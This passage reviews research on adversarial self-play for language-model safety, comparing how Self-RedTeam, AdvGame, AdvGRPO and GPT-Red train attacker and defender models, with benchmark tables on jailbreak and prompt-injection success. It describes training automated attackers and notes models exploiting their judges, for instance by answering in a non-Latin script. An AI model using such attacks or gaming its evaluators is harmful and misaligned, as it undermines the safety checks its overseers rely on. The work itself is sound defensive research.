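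The same network learns both roles from opposite rewards, and Liu and colleagues found it critical to normalise the rewards separately for each role. Suppose the reward depends only on harm, the attacker gets 1 for a success and −1 for a failure, and the defender is safe 90% of the time. The attacker's average reward is then −0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation turns the reward for a successful attack into 3.0 and for a failed one into −0.33. If the two roles shared one average, it would be zero and the rewards would stay at 1 and −1, so the rare successes would stand out much less from the many failures.

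### The equilibrium theorem

Liu and colleagues prove that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender gives a safe answer to every prompt. They assume that an unsafe answer scores −1, a safe one scores at least 0, and a refusal is always safe. If the defender answered some prompt unsafely at equilibrium, the attacker could send that prompt every time, so the defender's average score would have to be −1. But the defender could raise its average to at least 0 by refusing everything, so the players would not be at an equilibrium.

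The theorem doesn't show that training will reach an equilibrium, and "safe" means safe according to the classifier. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a useful model, because a defender that refuses everything gives a safe answer to every prompt.

Liu and colleagues account for usefulness by constraining the defender to answer harmless requests, and they argue that the theorem still applies. However, the proof relies on the strategy of refusing everything, which this constraint rules out. The proof would instead need a defender that can refuse every harmful request without refusing harmless ones, which is a much stronger assumption.

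### Training against a moving opponent

To find out what self-play adds, Liu and colleagues also trained an attacker alone, against a frozen defender. Self-play produced attacks that were 17.8% more diverse in meaning. In a separate analysis, GPT-4o sorted the attacks into 35 known strategies. The attacker trained alone used one strategy 86.3% of the time, while the most common strategy in self-play accounted for 29.8%. By the end of training, the attacker trained alone preserved the intent of the request only about 60% of the time.

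A defender trained alone, on a fixed set of prompts, quickly became almost perfectly harmless in training. It did less well on new attacks. The table gives attack success rates on two public collections of attack prompts, after training that also included examples of ordinary conversation:

| Model | WildJailbreak: before | Fixed prompts | Self-play | HarmBench: before | Fixed prompts | Self-play |
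|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3 billion parameters | 86.6% | 65.5% | 53.9% | 26.5% | 19.3% | 17.8% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 86.4% | 56.6% | 48.9% | 27.8% | 15.9% | 16.1% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 67.5% | 25.9% | 21.4% | 25.9% | 13.7% | 14.4% |

Self-play was better for all four models on WildJailbreak, but it made little difference for two of them on HarmBench. The plain requests used in training also came from WildJailbreak, so that test is closer to the training data. Self-play adds 50% more training examples, which may explain some of its advantage.

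Safety training can also make ordinary conversation worse. After self-play without the conversation examples, the 14-billion-parameter model's win rate against GPT-4o fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. With the examples, the win rate was 38.1%, but the attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 37.2%, compared with 27.2% without them.

### Rewards that don't favour gibberish

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that a zero-sum reward makes the attacker's job too easy. In their method, AdvGame, the ideal response is a direct answer if the request is harmless and a deflection if it is harmful. A deflection offers safe information on the subject without giving the harmful help. Gibberish is neither, so an attacker that earns the negative of the defender's reward can win by making the defender produce it.

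AdvGame instead swaps the two goals. On a harmful request the attacker earns a reward when the defender complies, and on a harmless one it earns a reward when the defender deflects. Some invented scores for a harmful request show the difference:

| Defender's response | Defender's score for deflection | Attacker's reward, zero-sum | Attacker's reward, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good deflection | 9 | −9 | 1 |
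| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful help | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The zero-sum reward gives the attacker as much for gibberish from the defender as for harmful help, while the swapped reward gives it nothing for gibberish, so the attacker has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. Kuba and colleagues had a similar problem with nonsense in Language Self-Play and added a quality score for both roles.

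AdvGame also uses separate models for the attacker and the defender. Paulus and colleagues argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is unsafe to release as a defender. They also expect shared weights to mix up the two objectives, for example by making the attacker refuse to attack.

The judge in AdvGame is a language model that compares two responses instead of scoring each one. The defender answers the same prompt twice, the judge picks the better answer $y_w$ over the worse one $y_l$, and the defender learns to lower

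$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the defender gives an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is that probability before training, $\beta$ is 0.1 and $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. The loss starts at 0.693. If the defender becomes twice as likely to give the better answer and half as likely to give the worse one, the loss falls to 0.626.

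The attacker learns in the same way from pairs of prompts. The judge compares two prompts by the defender's better answer to each, so the attacker in effect trains against a slightly improved defender. This resembles the one-step lookahead update rules. A prompt that changes the intent of the request automatically loses to one that preserves it.

A running average of each model's weights generates all the prompts and answers for training. Unlike the averaging in the GANs described earlier, this averaging affects the game, because each side learns from what the averaged models write.

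Paulus and colleagues compared the finished defender with Self-RedTeam's, both starting from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Test | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, attack success | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak, attack success | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% |
| DAN, attack success | 36.3% | 36.3% | 10.3% |
| WildJailbreak, harmless requests answered | 100% | 98.4% | 94.4% |

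For the Llama model, AdvGame also had lower attack success on HarmBench and WildJailbreak, but higher attack success on DAN, another collection of attack prompts, at 42.0% compared with 32.3%. It answered only 69.9% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, down from 98.8%, while Self-RedTeam answered 72.8%. Paulus and colleagues suspect that the Llama attacker was too weak to write a wide enough range of suspicious-looking harmless requests.

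They then changed one part of AdvGame at a time for the Qwen model:

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores each response separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| Latest weights instead of averaged ones | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

Training the attacker to attack mattered less than either the paired judging or the averaging. With separate scoring, the judge's rewards for both players looked better during training even though the defender was less safe, probably because the models had learned to exploit the judge.

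Averaging doesn't always help. In a version of AdvGame that used ordinary reinforcement learning on numerical scores, averaging raised attack success on WildJailbreak from 22.3% to 55.6%.

### Giving the attacker a head start

The attacker and defender may need different amounts of training before they can learn from each other. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that if neither model has special training, the defender dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering good ones. Almost every attack then fails, and the defender has little to learn from, like a solver whose problems are all too easy.

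Their method, AdvGRPO, first trains the attacker alone against GPT-4.1. It then trains the attacker and a new defender in turn, switching every ten steps. The attacker's reward depends on how well the response fits the harmful request ($a$), how harmful it is ($c$) and how detailed it is ($d$), each on a scale from 0 to 10:

$$A = \frac{a(c+d)}{200}$$

A response with scores of 9, 8 and 6 gives the attacker a reward of 0.63. On harmful requests, the defender receives $1 - A$. Half of the defender's training requests are harmless, and on these it is rewarded for relevant, detailed answers. The attacker receives a separate reward for keeping its prompts coherent and faithful to the request.

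The table gives attack success rates for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen defender, averaged over three runs, with the standard deviation between runs:

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9% ± 1.2 | 21.8% ± 5.4 | 22.9% ± 5.8 |
| No head start for the attacker | 7.1% ± 1.5 | 32.1% ± 16.9 | 29.4% ± 6.0 |
| Switching after every step | 6.0% ± 1.8 | 22.9% ± 6.6 | 28.2% ± 5.9 |

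The head start improved all three averages, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because there were only three runs and the results varied so much. The switching interval seems to matter less.

Increasing the attacker's size from 7 billion to 14 billion parameters also made the defender safer, with attack success on WildJailbreak falling from 31.7% to 21.2%. But the defender also answered fewer of WildJailbreak's harmless requests (88.8%, down from 95.6%), so some of the improvement may have come from refusing more often.

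The attacker gradually settled on a few strategies. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried rewarding it for less predictable wording, which made the attacks slightly more varied, mostly in superficial ways, but lowered their success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%. They suggest that the narrow range of strategies may explain why the defender remained fairly weak on DAN, and that the attacker needs a reward for varying its strategies as well as its wording.

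### Zero-sum rewards and shared weights

Self-RedTeam and AdvGame differ on whether the rewards should be zero-sum and whether the players should share weights. AdvGame's better results don't show which choices are better, because the methods also differ in their judges, their loss functions and their definitions of a good answer. AdvGame also had much more computation available. Its runs could take up to 48 hours on 16 processors, while Self-RedTeam's usually took two to four hours on four processors of the same type.

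Self-RedTeam is most comparable to the version of AdvGame that uses ordinary reinforcement learning on numerical scores. For the Qwen model, that version had an attack success rate of 14.9% on HarmBench and 22.3% on WildJailbreak, compared with 16.8% and 41.1% for Self-RedTeam. But the two methods differ in their rewards, weight sharing and judge. A direct test would change only one thing in AdvGame, either reversing the sign of the defender's reward or making the two players share weights.

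The argument about gibberish seems to depend more on what the judge scores than on whether the rewards cancel. In Self-RedTeam, a classifier would probably label gibberish as harmless and not a refusal. If the request was harmless, the defender would then get the maximum reward and the attacker would have nothing to gain. In AdvGRPO, the players' rewards for a response to a harmful request are also opposed, but gibberish is off-topic, so $A$ is close to zero and the attacker gets almost nothing. The defender could then benefit from writing gibberish. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the defender no reward if it answers an English request largely in a non-Latin script, which had been an easy way to fool the judge.

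The case against shared weights is plausible but untested. Self-RedTeam's defenders became safer while learning to attack, although training separate models might have produced even safer ones. Sharing weights saves memory because there is only one model to train. Separate models let engineers choose a different starting point for each role. Paulus and colleagues needed this for Llama. The standard model refused to write attacks, so they used a version without its safety training as the attacker.

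### GPT-Red

OpenAI has trained an attacker on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that a model reads while working, such as a web page or an email. The attacker, also called GPT-Red, can usually change only one such item, and it gets no reward if it breaks the rules. It can test several versions of an attack on the defender before submitting one. The defender earns its reward by resisting the attack and completing its original task, so it has no incentive to abandon the task.

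Most of the evidence about how the two sides learn comes from small controlled runs with a smaller defender. The attack success rate repeatedly fell and recovered. (The graph's caption calls this a large run, but the main text places it among the controlled experiments.) Wallace and colleagues attribute the falls to the defender learning to resist one kind of attack, and the recoveries to the attacker finding another.

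The same curve could come from circling, where the attacker returns to old attacks that the defender has forgotten how to resist. To check, Wallace and colleagues matched saved attackers against saved defenders from different stages of training. Later attackers were almost always better against every defender, which is strong evidence that the attacker was making progress. The defender also resisted new attacks better as training went on. It improved faster and ended up more robust than defenders trained against frozen attackers, including those that could test their attacks first.

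In preliminary runs with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training it against many defenders with different weaknesses encouraged more varied attacks. In an early run with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one defender didn't always work on the others, so the attacker had learned to adapt to its opponent.

The full-scale run started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent production models. GPT-Red trained against models up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used its attacks as training data for GPT-5.6, the company's newest model at the time. The main results for GPT-5.6 were:

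| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red attacks it in scenarios kept out of training | Under 4% of attacks succeed |
| Attacks written by people in an earlier competition | None succeed, after correcting one grading error |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and unfamiliar types of task | It resists between just over 50% and 89% |

The figure of under 4% is therefore one of the most favourable. Some failures in the last row may be grading errors, which Wallace and colleagues say sometimes prevent any model from reaching 100%.

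On one difficult class of attack, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attempts and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of GPT-Red. But the improvement is large and GPT-Red specialises in this class of attack, so training on its attacks probably accounts for much of the change.

### Reading a falling attack success rate

If the attack success rate falls during training, the defender may have become stronger, but the attacker may also have become worse, or the defender may be refusing more requests of every kind. Matching saved models against one another and checking the answers to harmless requests can separate these cases. Suppose the rate falls from 40% to 10%. In some simplified, invented examples, the tests would give:

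| Test | Defender is stronger | Attacker is worse | Defender refuses more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late attacker against late defender | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Early attacker against late defender | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Late attacker against early defender | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| Harmless requests answered by late defender | 95% | 95% | 30% |

The last row matters because some of the lowest attack success rates come from models that refuse too much. When Paulus and colleagues trained Llama with ordinary reinforcement learning on numerical scores, attacks succeeded only 1.7% of the time on HarmBench, 1.5% on WildJailbreak and 0.3% on DAN, all far below the rates for their main method. But the model answered only 45.6% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests. Similarly, Self-RedTeam without private reasoning reduced attack success against Llama on WildJailbreak from 67.5% to 2.4%, but the share of harmless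 requests answered fell from 98.4% to 52.8%.

A flat rate is also hard to interpret. Bullwinkel and colleagues chose their final defender from the point where the attacker's reward levelled off. They reasoned that neither side improves after that and that further training could overfit the defender to a few strategies. That may be right if the attacker has already become repetitive, but the reward would also level off if both sides were improving at the same speed.

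Rates from different studies are hard to compare even when the model and the test are the same. For the original 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on WildJailbreak, Liu and colleagues measured 86.4%, Bullwinkel and colleagues 85.9%, and Paulus and colleagues 69.6%. Paulus and colleagues used a different judge, which scored whether the answer was harmful, not whether the model had refused.

The number of attempts matters too. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

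$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 34% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because some tasks are much harder to attack than others and so real attempts aren't independent. Even so, a low success rate per attempt offers limited protection against an attacker who can keep trying.

Attackers from outside the training run are a harder test. By the end of training, Self-RedTeam's defenders were harmless in nearly 100% of rounds. Liu and colleagues also tested them with X-Teaming, an automated method that plans multi-turn attacks. Training lowered X-Teaming's success rate against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model only from 88% to 80% when it used ten plans for each harmful request. AdvGame's Qwen defender held up well against PAIR, which writes readable prompts and succeeded 7.2% of the time. GCG, which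 produces unreadable strings of characters, succeeded 25.3% of the time. AdvGame trains only on readable attacks, so its weaker protection against GCG isn't surprising.

The most demanding test of a finished defender is to freeze it and train a new attacker against it. When Tseng and colleagues did this with Go programs, new attackers beat defenders that had survived nine rounds of attack and defence. GPT-Red attacked successive OpenAI models in the same scenarios, and its success rate fell with each newer model, so the defenders got better at resisting this attacker. But its low success rate against GPT-5.6 is weaker evidence of robustness than a frozen-defender test would give, because GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks but GPT-Red had never trained against GPT-5.6. Training GPT-Red further against a frozen GPT-5.6 would give a better estimate of how exploitable the model still is.
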